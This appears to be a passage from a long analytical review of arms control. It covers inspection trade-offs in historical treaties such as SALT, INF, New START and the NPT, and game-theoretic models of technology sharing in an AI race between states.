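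Armies and air forces were harder to watch. Conscription gave France a large reserve of trained men, and a factory that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers. Inspectors could in principle have checked limits on both, as Allied inspectors had done in defeated Germany. Britain refused inspections because some of its military stocks had "dwindled to a dangerously low level". If France learned this, it might stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The United States feared that inspectors would show Japan how weakly it had defended the Philippines.

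This is a better test than Iraq because the same states, in the same years, accepted limits on one kind of weapon and rejected them on others. Coe and Vaynman also looked for evidence that governments just wanted to limit offensive weapons, and found little. But Britain's fear does not quite match the model, because Britain worried about losing an ally's confidence at least as much as about an enemy exploiting its weakness.

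National intelligence also proved less reliable than the Admiralty believed. Germany announced the battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons, but it displaced 41,700. The Admiralty rejected its own intelligence service's estimates and fully accepted the truth only seventeen months after the British had sunk the ship, according to *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026), a critical history from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute. Spies could count battleships but not determine their displacement. Coe and Vaynman note that governments did not expect to detect small excesses and did not think them important, but the *Bismarck*'s excess of 19 per cent is harder to dismiss.

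### From the Freeze to SALT I

In 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels, with inspectors on each other's territory. The Soviet Union refused. American officials privately decided that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own weapons plants either. Eight years later, the two governments signed the SALT I agreements, which limited missile launchers and required no inspectors. (Coe and Vaynman's appendix dates SALT I to 1979, which makes the gap look much longer.)

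Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to spy satellites. Satellites could see silos and submarines but could not reliably count missiles, so negotiators limited the silos and submarines instead.

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) give more weight to a change in the rockets. In 1962 American intelligence could already identify the main Soviet launch sites, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for its missiles and its space programme. By 1971 the missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres, so analysts could easily tell them apart. Jane Vaynman co-wrote both papers. The two explanations are compatible, and under either one, each superpower could now check the other's missiles without sending inspectors.

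The Soviet Union had also caught up with the United States by the time of SALT I, a third change that had little to do with monitoring. In 1964 it had fewer weapons, so a freeze would have kept it behind. Germany had seen no advantage in Churchill's proposed pause for the same reason. Comparing two negotiations cannot show which of these changes mattered most.

### The scanner at the factory gate

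Satellites could not do the same for missiles on mobile launchers, which could move at night. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987, after an earlier attempt had failed. It eliminated all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused because it expected the inspectors to look for weaknesses in its other weapons. American officials later realised that the same rule would let Soviet inspectors into plants that worked on stealth technology and advanced radar. Some called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because the Soviets could have demanded to inspect a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended against any on-site inspections.

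The negotiators eventually settled on much narrower inspections. One Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25, which had the same first stage but second stages of different sizes. American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that could measure the second stage without anyone opening the missile's canister. It could reveal a banned missile while showing little about the permitted one. The Soviets remained wary and later complained that the scanner's images were several centimetres larger than the agreement allowed.

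Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about the danger of inspections. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the general staff objected that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions there were. The politicians outvoted him. They had concluded that inspections would embarrass the armed forces but would not do much to change the balance of power.

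The scanner is good evidence that clever design can ease the trade-off. The Soviet change of mind is harder to interpret. Gorbachev wanted better relations with the United States, and a leader who wants an agreement may judge its risks to be smaller. Most of the evidence of how dangerous Soviet leaders thought inspections were also comes from memoirs and records of the same decisions that the theory is meant to explain.

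### What the cases can prove

Coe and Vaynman chose these cases because they differ in period, weapons and the states involved. The cases are important because their arms races account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. But there are only a handful of them, and Coe and Vaynman already knew how each had ended when they judged how dangerous inspections had seemed.

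Other Cold War evidence suggests that the trade-off was widely understood. In 1951, the CIA reported that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also put American secrets at greater risk. The Soviet Union did not oppose all inspections on principle, since in 1959 it accepted them in Antarctica, where they posed no threat to its forces elsewhere. But the United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have accepted itself, because it expected the Soviet Union to refuse and take the blame.

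The cases are convincing evidence that the trade-off has blocked or reshaped major agreements, but they cannot show how often it is the main reason states fail to agree. Some rivals may never reach the point of discussing inspections, because one of them expects to win the race.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is hard to reconcile with Coe and Vaynman's conditions. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provided for no inspections. National intelligence was a poor substitute, since a small laboratory can make such weapons with equipment that also makes vaccines. Under their theory, this should have prevented a deal, but the United States and the Soviet Union both joined.

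The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and foreign experts disagreed about the cause for more than a decade. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military had been responsible. A Soviet scientist who defected to Britain in 1989 had already revealed how large the programme was. As in Iraq, outsiders learned more from a defector than from years of intelligence work.

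Coe and Vaynman define a deal as an arrangement under which neither side arms. By that definition, the Biological Weapons Convention was never a deal between the superpowers. Their theory explains why the convention failed better than it explains why the superpowers signed it. The United States gave up little by signing because it had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, while the Soviet Union could sign and continue its weapons programme. Counting signed treaties will therefore overstate how often states have solved the problem of monitoring.

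The discovery of the Soviet programme did not lead to inspections either. Coe and Vaynman cite a history of the programme by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who write that in 1991 the United States opposed stronger monitoring under the convention, mainly to protect its own research on defences against biological attack. The United States was still unsure at the time whether the Soviet programme had ended.

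### Why some technologies are harder to inspect

Vaynman and Volpe use two properties of a technology to try to predict whether it will cause such trouble. The first is how easily an observer can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones, which determines how much monitoring a treaty needs. This ease depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from civilian to military use. The second is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which determines how much else an inspector might learn. Their examples fall into four groups.

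| | Military use is easy to distinguish | Military use is hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Few obstacles: long-range missiles from 1970, space technology before 1970 | Inspections are necessary but tolerable: nuclear and chemical technology |
| **Many uses** | Inspections are risky but less necessary: warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, drones, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970 |

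The number of uses a technology has affects whether states accept inspections, as the nuclear case shows. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so only inspectors can tell which it is doing. States accepted such inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about a country's other military forces.

Space technology moved from the easiest group to the hardest. Early satellites did only a few things, and American intelligence could tell what they were for. In 1967 the superpowers agreed, without any inspections, not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. By the late 1970s, when they discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons, the same spacecraft could approach a satellite to repair or disable it. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that it was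 not a weapon but struggled to prove this, and the talks failed. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might reveal too much about American satellites.

Vaynman and Volpe's study covers 24 technologies, which avoids the weakness of relying on a few chosen cases, as Coe and Vaynman did. Some technologies changed groups, making 29 cases in all. States reached only one agreement in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention. However, the dead zone contains just five cases and the easiest group only two, and Vaynman and Volpe classified the cases themselves. They also focus on technology and do not claim that it alone determines the outcome.

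The history of space technology suggests that states should negotiate early, before a technology has many uses. At that stage, inspectors would learn little beyond what the treaty covers. But the states would also know less about what they were giving up, and each might still hope to gain a large lead.

### Agreements in uncertain times

Technology cannot explain why the superpowers agreed on intermediate-range missiles in 1987 rather than 1983. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) argues that political upheaval makes arms control more likely, because a new leader or public unrest makes a rival less sure of its earlier judgement. In Vaynman's account, this uncertainty, which most research treats as a cause of conflict, can also lead states to try agreements that they would previously have considered pointless or unnecessary.

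Suppose, for example, that mutual restraint is worth 3 to a state. If its rival cheats, the state loses 10 without inspections but only 1 with them, because inspectors catch the cheating early. Inspections themselves reduce the value of an agreement by 0.5. A state that thinks its rival is 90 per cent likely to cheat will refuse any agreement, since even one with inspections is worth −1.1 on average. If a change of leader lowers that estimate to 60 per cent, an agreement with inspections is worth 0.1, so the state will accept one even though it still thinks its rival will probably cheat.

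States on good terms move in the other direction. At a 5 per cent chance of cheating, informal restraint without inspections is the best choice in the example. If upheaval raises the chance to 20 per cent, the state wants some monitoring. Vaynman calls this route "hedging" and expects it to produce formal agreements with light monitoring, such as data exchanges. States that had expected each other to cheat take the "risking" route. They are still rivals and fear violations, so they insist on intrusive monitoring.

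The INF Treaty is a leading example of risking. In September 1987 American officials were still arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders intended to cooperate, while Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's falling popularity and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. In an earlier doctoral thesis, also called *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2014) tested the argument on agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. Both changes of leadership and public unrest made an agreement more likely, after allowing for other causes.

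The statistical evidence shows that this pattern extends beyond Gorbachev, but not that uncertainty itself caused it. New leaders may reach more agreements because some of them want peace and their rivals can see that. Upheaval can also bring a more hostile government to power. Agreements are still uncommon. Vaynman counts about 225 since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states.

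### When nobody punishes a violation

Coe and Vaynman's model and the one in *Agreements Have a Clock* both assume that a state will respond once it detects cheating. Dodge argues that democracies usually do not, because governments that have negotiated a treaty are reluctant to tell voters it has failed. Instead, they play down violations or spend years discussing them. The American strategist Fred Iklé made a similar point in the early 1960s, when he wrote that "detecting violations is not enough".

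Germany after the First World War is Dodge's strongest example. For several years, Allied inspectors could go almost anywhere in the country, and they found clear evidence of illegal rearmament, but Britain and France did very little about it. Philip Noel-Baker, a British politician who campaigned for disarmament, later wrote that after 1925 the Allies had lacked the will to enforce the treaty. Coe and Vaynman cite the same inspections as proof that monitoring could work. Both views can be right, since the inspectors found the violations but their governments failed to act.

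Dodge's later examples follow a similar course. The United States discovered in 1983 that the Soviet Union was building a radar at Krasnoyarsk, and declared in 1985 that the radar broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the part of SALT I that limited missile defences. The Soviet Union admitted the violation only in 1989. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty. It repeated the charge for years while Russia expanded the forbidden activity, and in 2019 the United States withdrew from the treaty.

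In Coe and Vaynman's condition, weak enforcement has the same effect as weak detection. In the first example, A needed an 18 per cent chance of detecting B's efforts in each period to deter B. If A responded to only half of what it detected, it would need a 36 per cent chance. If it responded to less than about 18 per cent of what it detected, even perfect detection would not deter B.

In *No Losers*, an essay on the future of nuclear arms control, Perkovich accepts that Russia has often cheated but points out that the Soviet Union eventually corrected the violation at Krasnoyarsk and complied with the treaty. He says the United States has tended to withdraw from agreements instead of cheating on them. It left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, although Russia and Iran were complying. A state considering a treaty therefore has to worry about open withdrawal as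 well as secret violations. Perkovich adds that cheating may be a sign that the military balance has shifted since the signing, in which case the parties might save the treaty by adjusting its terms.

Dodge is right that detection without a response deters nobody, but this does not support Dodge's suggestion that the United States would be safer without treaties. A list of violations shows what went wrong under each treaty but not what the parties would have built without it. The naval treaties, for instance, held down spending on large warships for more than a decade before Germany and Japan abandoned them. Krasnoyarsk does not clearly support either side. The violation ended, but Dodge attributes this to political change in Moscow rather than American pressure.

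### The end of New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads. Each country could count the other's silos and submarines by satellite, but inspectors had to visit bases to check how many warheads a missile carried. Both countries had completed the required reductions by 2018.

In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in New START's inspections and data exchanges. President Vladimir Putin said it was absurd to expect Russia to admit American inspectors while the West was helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases. Whether or not this was his real reason, he was appealing to the transparency-security trade-off. Russia had accepted the same inspections for years, but the war allowed it to claim that letting Americans see its bases had become more dangerous.

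Russia said it would continue to respect New START's limit on warheads, but the United States now had to rely on its own intelligence to check. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor, which ended the last binding limits on the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons and each side's right to inspect the other's.

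## Can sharing technology keep a laggard out of the race?

A state that is behind might agree to leave the race if the leader shared some of its technology in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the leader shares older discoveries that it has already tested, and the laggard stops pursuing the most dangerous technology. The bargain is self-enforcing, meaning that each state keeps to it because breaking it would leave that state worse off. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants and helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully. The paper is a preliminary draft, still dated July 2022 in *International institutions and agreements*, a list of publications from Stafford's research centre, GovAI.

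### Moves, payoffs and trigger

In the model, two states accumulate AI discoveries, and the leader starts ahead of the laggard by a known number. Each period has four steps.

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1.
2. A state that does research makes a discovery with probability ν. With probability φ it also causes a failure, such as an accident, which costs both states λ.
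3. Each discovery that goes beyond everything known so far has a probability θ of being "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. Nobody knows in advance which discovery it will be.
4. If the race continues, the state that is ahead decides how many of its extra discoveries to share.

If only one state has a discovery, it gets α from it in every later period. If both have it, each gets α/2. After the race, the winner gains τ per period and the loser loses κ. A payoff of 1 in the next period is worth δ now. The laggard can use shared discoveries without risk of failure, because the leader has already found out how to use them safely.

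Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Whenever it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. It no longer has to share once it reaches transformative AI. If the leader ever fails to share, or the laggard does any research, both stop cooperating for good, a threat game theorists call a grim trigger.

If the laggard agrees to stay out of the race in return for a share of the leader's new technology, the leader is certain to win, the laggard gets the technology without paying for research, and there are about half as many failures. But the bargain hardly slows the race, because the leader works as fast as before. It makes the race safer mainly because a second state is no longer repeating the leader's mistakes.

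### A gap of exactly two

Stafford and Trager's worked case uses δ = 0.95, ν = 0.4, θ = 0.1, τ = 1, κ = 4, α = 0.9 and λφ = 0.25, where λφ is the expected loss per period from failures in one state's research. The two states cooperate only if one is exactly two discoveries ahead. The table gives payoffs calculated from the paper's rules.

| Gap | Laggard's gain from the bargain, compared with racing | Leader's loss if it withholds a discovery and restarts the race | Leader's cost of sharing a discovery | Who breaks the bargain |
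|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.1 | 11.7 | 8.6 | The laggard |
| 2 | 2.2 | 9.3 | 8.6 | Nobody |
| 3 | 5.8 | 8.1 | 8.6 | The leader |

A laggard that is only one discovery behind has a good enough chance of winning to prefer a race. The leader loses the same amount by sharing a discovery at every gap. Sharing brings it 0.45 less in each later period, and receiving 1 in every later period is worth 0.95/0.05 = 19 now, so the total loss is 19 × 0.45 = 8.55. But the leader loses less from a race when it is further ahead. At a gap of three, restarting the race would lose it less than 8.55, so it does better to keep its latest discovery.

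At a gap of three, both states would be better off with the bargain than with a race. They face a commitment problem, because the laggard knows that the leader will break its promise to share as soon as it makes a new discovery. The leader might solve this by giving away one discovery when it signs, which would reduce the gap to two. Stafford and Trager do not consider this, but their payoffs imply that it would be worthwhile, because a leader that is two ahead and has just made a discovery faces the same choice. A leader that was four ahead would have to give away two discoveries at once, and would lose more than it gained.

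### The hopeless laggard and Goldilocks

Stafford and Trager prove that the "Hopeless Laggard effect", in which a race is easy to prevent if the laggard is far enough behind, occurs only if α, the benefit of each ordinary discovery, is below a certain threshold. Above that threshold, the laggard does research for the sake of those benefits even if it has no hope of reaching transformative AI first. The leader then shares its technology only if the laggard is close enough to be a threat, and the laggard stops only if it is not too close. The evidence for this "Goldilocks effect" comes partly from numerical calculations rather than a complete proof.

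With the other values from the worked case, the paper's rules give these ranges.

| Benefit of each discovery (α) | What can prevent a race |
|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | A laggard that is far enough behind gives up without any payment |
| 0.33 to 0.5 | Sharing works however far behind the laggard is |
| 0.5 to 1.03 | Sharing works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large |
| Above 1.03 | Sharing does not work at any gap |

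The boundary at α = 0.5 depends on how much failures harm the leader. The leader gives up α/2 per period when it shares a discovery, but if sharing keeps the laggard from doing research, the leader avoids harm from failures worth 0.25 per period. It therefore has reason to share when α is below 0.5, even with a laggard that could never overtake it. A leader that worried more about accidents in other countries would have reason to share at higher values of α, which would make it a more reliable partner.

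Higher stakes can also help the two sides reach a bargain. If the harm to the loser, κ, falls from 4 to 1 in the worked case, the laggard accepts the bargain at every gap, but the leader always refuses because it no longer fears losing enough. This goes against the usual view that states cooperate more easily when less is at stake. The effect depends on the laggard having a real chance of winning, since otherwise the leader has little to fear from even a very damaging defeat.

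### Why money may not work

A leader could instead pay the laggard to stay out, but the gap would then widen with every discovery. Suppose the laggard would give up without payment once it was five discoveries behind. The leader would stop paying at that point. A laggard four behind would know that the next discovery might end the payments, so it would start racing while it still had a chance. The leader would foresee this and stop paying at a gap of four. The same reasoning applies at three, and so on back to the start, so the states never reach an agreement. A single large payment at the outset also fails, because the laggard can take the money and race anyway.

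Sharing avoids this because the gap does not widen. The laggard can always return to the race with the same chance of winning as before, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing.

Money can still work if discoveries are rare, because the payments then last long enough to satisfy the laggard. In some versions of Stafford and Trager's model, only money works. Money also lets the gap grow, which makes an unexpected event less likely to restart a race. Sharing does better when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is far off. Stafford and Trager also mention letting the laggard use the leader's technology without learning how it works, for instance through an online service. That would probably have the same weakness as money, because the laggard would fall further behind in what it could build for itself.

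The leader could go further and share everything. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a model of competing AI companies, finds that open source gives each company the same incentive as a coordinated slowdown, provided that every finding reaches every company at once. A leading state would have little reason to accept this. In Stafford and Trager's worked case, a state that gave up a lead of two would lose 17.1 in benefits and would no longer be certain of winning.

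### When one side cannot see

Stafford and Trager tested whether the bargain could survive without full monitoring. In one extension of their model, the laggard can do research in secret while still receiving the leader's discoveries. It cannot use its own discoveries without revealing them, and a failure exposes its cheating. In their calculations, cheating benefits the laggard for some parameter values but not others. The laggard is most likely to comply when failures are common or damaging, or when transformative AI is so far off that a chance of winning is not worth years of research.

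In the worked case, cheating often appears to benefit the laggard. A laggard two discoveries behind could do research in secret until it made one, then race openly from only one behind. Under the paper's rules, this would be worthwhile unless each period of secret research had at least a 45 per cent chance of causing a failure that exposed it. A bargain that works when research is visible may therefore need inspectors when research can be hidden.

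In the other extension, the laggard cannot see whether the leader has discovered anything. The leader promises to share one discovery at fixed intervals, whatever progress it makes. If bad luck slows the leader for long enough, the laggard catches up and the leader has nothing left to share. The laggard cannot tell this from cheating, so the bargain ends even though both sides have kept to it. Stafford and Trager find that such a bargain can still be an equilibrium if the chance and benefit of a discovery are both moderate and transformative AI is unlikely to come soon.

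These results show that sharing can sometimes work when only one side can monitor the other. They do not cover the case where neither side can, because each extension hides only one side's behaviour.

### If the gap is private

Both extensions also assume that the two states know the gap when the bargain begins. The paper has no result for states that do not know it, so what would happen then is inferred from the payoffs in the worked case.

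A laggard that does not know whether it is one or two discoveries behind will accept the bargain only if it thinks there is at most about a 36 per cent chance that it is one behind. A leader that is two ahead could therefore face an avoidable race because it cannot prove its lead. If instead the leader does not know whether the laggard is two or three behind, the leader will go on sharing only if it thinks there is at least a 38 per cent chance that the gap is two.

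The states could not settle this by telling each other how large the gap was. A leader that was one ahead would claim to be two ahead, because the bargain is worth about 37 to it and a race only about 21. A laggard that was three behind would claim to be two behind, so that the leader would take its threat seriously. The leader could prove its lead by handing over discoveries that the laggard did not have, but each one would reduce the lead. Independent inspectors who reported only whether the gap was within the right range might work better, if both states trusted them with their secrets.

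*Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives another reason for revealing progress. When two AI firms have agreed to slow down, one that secretly returns to full speed builds a lasting lead before the other notices. If the agreed pace is half of full speed and discovery takes six months, the lead is three months. Firms can therefore benefit from committing to reveal their models' capabilities before release.

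Whether a state would want to look stronger or weaker than it is depends on the kind of agreement. In Roussel and colleagues' model of a moratorium, a larger gap makes the leader more willing to join, because it is less likely to lose its place, and the laggard less willing. In Stafford and Trager's technology-sharing bargain, a larger gap makes the leader less willing to agree and the laggard more willing. A laggard that wanted a moratorium might therefore try to look weak so that the leader felt safe joining, while one negotiating for technology might want to look strong.

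### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Four had them then, and nine do now. Stafford and Trager attribute this slower spread partly to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970. Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50* describes an exchange in which states without nuclear weapons promised never to seek them, while the five that had them promised to help the others with peaceful nuclear technology and to work towards disarmament.

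The United States and the Soviet Union added the exchange to the original plan during negotiations. By the end of 1966, they had agreed to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to other states. Many of those states objected that this would divide the world permanently into two classes, and Argentina spoke of "the disarmament of the disarmed". From the second half of 1967, the superpowers revised the draft to guarantee access to civilian technology and a wide exchange of equipment and information. The United Nations General Assembly approved the text in June 1968.

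Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect in this history. In 1958, American intelligence judged several of the objecting countries capable of building a bomb within ten years, so the superpowers had reason to make concessions. Most other countries were far enough from a bomb to prefer help with nuclear energy. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons. Their refusal fits the idea that a state with a good chance of success will refuse, but each also had dangerous enemies, which would explain it equally well.

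The treaty differs from the model because the United States and the Soviet Union made their offer to countries that were mostly much weaker. They kept racing against each other, and neither offered the other anything to stop. The NPT is therefore evidence that sharing can help keep distant laggards out, but it provides little evidence about two great powers that are nearly level.

At first, access to nuclear technology also did not consistently depend on restraint. Stafford and Trager cite the historian Dane Swango, who argues that the United States did not consider itself committed to helping states that gave up nuclear weapons, and that it helped some states that had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). India's nuclear explosion in 1974 changed this. In *Supply to Deny*, Gibbons (2019) found that most major suppliers then required recipients to join non-proliferation agreements,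 and that the offer of technology persuaded some states to join the NPT.

### Did the treaty reduce proliferation?

Almost every country has joined the NPT, and few have built nuclear weapons. But states that never wanted the bomb had good reason to join, so the treaty may have attracted those states rather than restrained the ones that did want it. Simply comparing members with non-members cannot show which explanation is right. According to *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, six of 13 statistical studies associated the treaty with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

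Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to deal with this problem in a 2016 study. They used a statistical model to estimate how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then compared members with non-members that had seemed about as likely to join. CSIS reports that they put the annual chance of pursuing nuclear weapons at 1.14 per cent for members and 6.65 per cent for non-members. If these chances stayed the same every year, about 11 per cent of members and 50 per cent of non-members would pursue the bomb within a decade.

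This is the best statistical evidence that the treaty worked, but it cannot rule out hidden differences between the two groups. A government that secretly wants the bomb will try to look like one that does not, so the data will not show its true intentions. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their result. It is hard to judge whether they are that large, because historians often disagree about when a secret programme began or ended.

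Technology sharing was also only one part of the treaty. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* gives more weight to inspections, which helped reveal the programmes in North Korea and Iran, although the IAEA missed Iraq's before 1991 and a Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. In an earlier model, Coe and Vaynman attributed the treaty's success during the Cold War to collusion between the superpowers, which kept their allies in line. CSIS replies that the treaty outlasted the Cold War and that its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. Even if the treaty cut proliferation as much as Fuhrmann and Lupu estimate, nobody has shown how much of the reduction was due to shared technology.

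### Did civilian aid spread the bomb?

The most serious objection to the NPT's bargain is that nuclear knowledge can be used for both power stations and weapons. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. Even training scientists raised the risk. Kroenig, in *Importing the Bomb*, also found that transfers of sensitive nuclear materials and technology were an important cause of proliferation.

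Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, reached the more reassuring conclusion that countries with nuclear energy programmes were no more likely than others to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Such programmes attract monitoring and give a country more to lose from sanctions. According to a press report, *Nuclear energy programs do not increase likelihood of proliferation, study finds* (2017), more than 15 countries have sought the bomb since the first nuclear power reactor began operating, but only five (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan) had an energy programme first.

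These findings conflict less than they appear to. Fuhrmann and Kroenig studied foreign help, while Miller studied energy programmes, which many countries have had without receiving the most sensitive technology. Stafford and Trager point out that in Fuhrmann's study, countries that had joined the NPT were less likely to start a weapons programme. Aid can make a bomb easier to build, while the conditions attached to it can make a country less willing to try. The net effect depends on what the supplier shares and how firmly it insists on the conditions.

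Stafford and Trager's model leaves out much of this danger because its leader is always moving ahead. The laggard receives one discovery for each new one the leader makes, so it never gets closer to overtaking. They regard the nuclear case as essentially similar, with the leader having already made its breakthrough at the start. But a country seeking a nuclear weapon only needs to match what American scientists could do in 1945, and every useful transfer brings it nearer to that. A bargain over AI would face the same danger if older discoveries were enough to cause a disaster.

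A country close to having a bomb can also try to use its progress as leverage. In The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction*, IAEA head Rafael Grossi criticises Iran for this kind of bluffing. Iran boasted that it had everything needed for a bomb, including uranium enriched almost to weapons grade, and asked the world to believe it would never build one.

North Korea, the only country to have left the NPT, withdrew in 2003 and first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader would respond to such a defection by racing, but this threat means little when the leader has had the weapon for decades. Other states could only withhold further help, impose sanctions or use force.

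## Who punishes a violation, and can an outsider do it?

The usual punishment for breaking an arms treaty is that the other side stops keeping it too. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) gives the example of the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere. If either superpower had resumed testing, the other would easily have noticed and could have done the same. In a technology race, this threat deters cheating only if the victim would rather race than give way and can still catch up.

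In Fearon's model, a state that keeps a deal receives z a year. If it cheats, it receives a larger amount, a, until its rival notices after L years. Both states then abandon the deal for good and lose c a year. A state that discounts the future at a rate of ρ a year will keep the deal if

ρL ≤ ln[(a + c)/(a − z)].

Suppose a is 2, c is 1, and the deal gives one state 0.8 and the other 0.2. The state with the worse terms has more reason to cheat. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, it will still keep the deal if its rival would notice cheating within 5.1 years.

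This limit is generous because the punishment in the model ends all the benefits of cheating. Suppose instead that there is a chance q that the cheat's lead has become permanent by the time the rival notices, so that the cheat receives a for ever. Extending Fearon's condition in this way gives

(1 − q)e^(−ρL) ≥ (a − z)/(a + c).

The right side is 0.6 in the example, so if q is above 40 per cent, the state will cheat even if it values the distant future as much as the present. Fearon makes a related point about civil wars, where a faction that breaks a settlement can destroy its opponents or weaken them too much to retaliate.

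States can also protect themselves by staying strong enough that brief cheating by a rival would not matter. *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) models two states that add weapons one unit at a time and can attack whenever they like. If they expect the build-up to be worth its cost, they stop at the first level where neither could win by adding one more unit before the other reacted. If an attacker needs one and a half times as many weapons as the defender to win, they stop at three units each. If it needs only 1.1 times as many, they stop at eleven. Poor monitoring raises this level, because a state can add more weapons before its rival notices. Treaties that make deeper cuts therefore need better monitoring.

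### Why a lasting treaty is harder to negotiate

Governments that care about the future are less likely to break a treaty, but they may also take longer to agree on one. Before the states in Fearon's 1998 model can keep a deal, they have to choose between two, and each holds out for the one it prefers. If neither gives in at once, the average delay is

(x − y)/(ρ[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]),

where x and y are what the first state would receive under its preferred deal and under the other one, and c₁ and c₂ are what the two states lose each year without a deal. The table uses the numbers from the example above, with x = 0.8 and y = 0.2.

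| Discount rate | Slowest detection that still deters cheating | Average delay before agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 years | 0.5 years |
| 10% | 5.1 years | 2.5 years |
| 2% | 25.5 years | 12.5 years |

A more patient state minds the delay less, and it gains more from winning the better terms because it expects to enjoy them for a long time.

Fearon also considers states that do not know how much the lack of a deal is costing their rival. In this version, the preferred deal gives a state 1 a year and the other deal gives it nothing. Each state's yearly loss without a deal is equally likely to be anything between 1 and 2. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a state that loses 2 a year gives in at once, one that loses 1.5 holds out for 4 years and one that loses 1.1 holds out for 17. Holding out shows that a state can bear the race, which it could not prove by simply saying so. On average,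 the states agree after (1 − ln 2)/ρ, or about 3.1 years. (Fearon prints (ln 8 − 1)/ρ, which would be 10.8 years, but this is when the more stubborn state would have given in. Bargaining ends when the first one does.)

Fearon interprets the early Cold War as a contest of this kind. In June 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not "indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output". He wanted to keep racing because he expected better terms later. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded instead that most American officials preferred the race to any agreement they could imagine. It is hard to tell which reading is right, because a government waiting for better terms also rejects the terms on offer.

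Fearon's model allows only two deals. If states can offer compromises, they may agree sooner, though theorists have found that long delays can still occur. Deadlines also help states agree sooner. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made the decisive concessions in May 1967, just before the American president's authority to negotiate ran out. The model also implies that states agree faster when the benefits of cooperation will last only a short time. Governments might therefore find a pause of fixed length easier to negotiate than permanent limits.

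Studies of negotiations often report that diplomats argue much more about terms than about cheating. Fearon warns that enforcement can still be a serious problem. Governments rarely negotiate seriously over a deal they expect to be unenforceable, so the cases where enforcement is hardest leave few negotiations to study.

### Attacking on suspicion

A state that could not catch up after a violation might attack before its rival succeeded. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) finds that this threat keeps the peace if the state can see everything its rival builds, because it deters the rival from arming. If some of the rival's work can go unnoticed, the rival may try to finish a weapon in secret. Knowing this, the state may attack without conclusive evidence.

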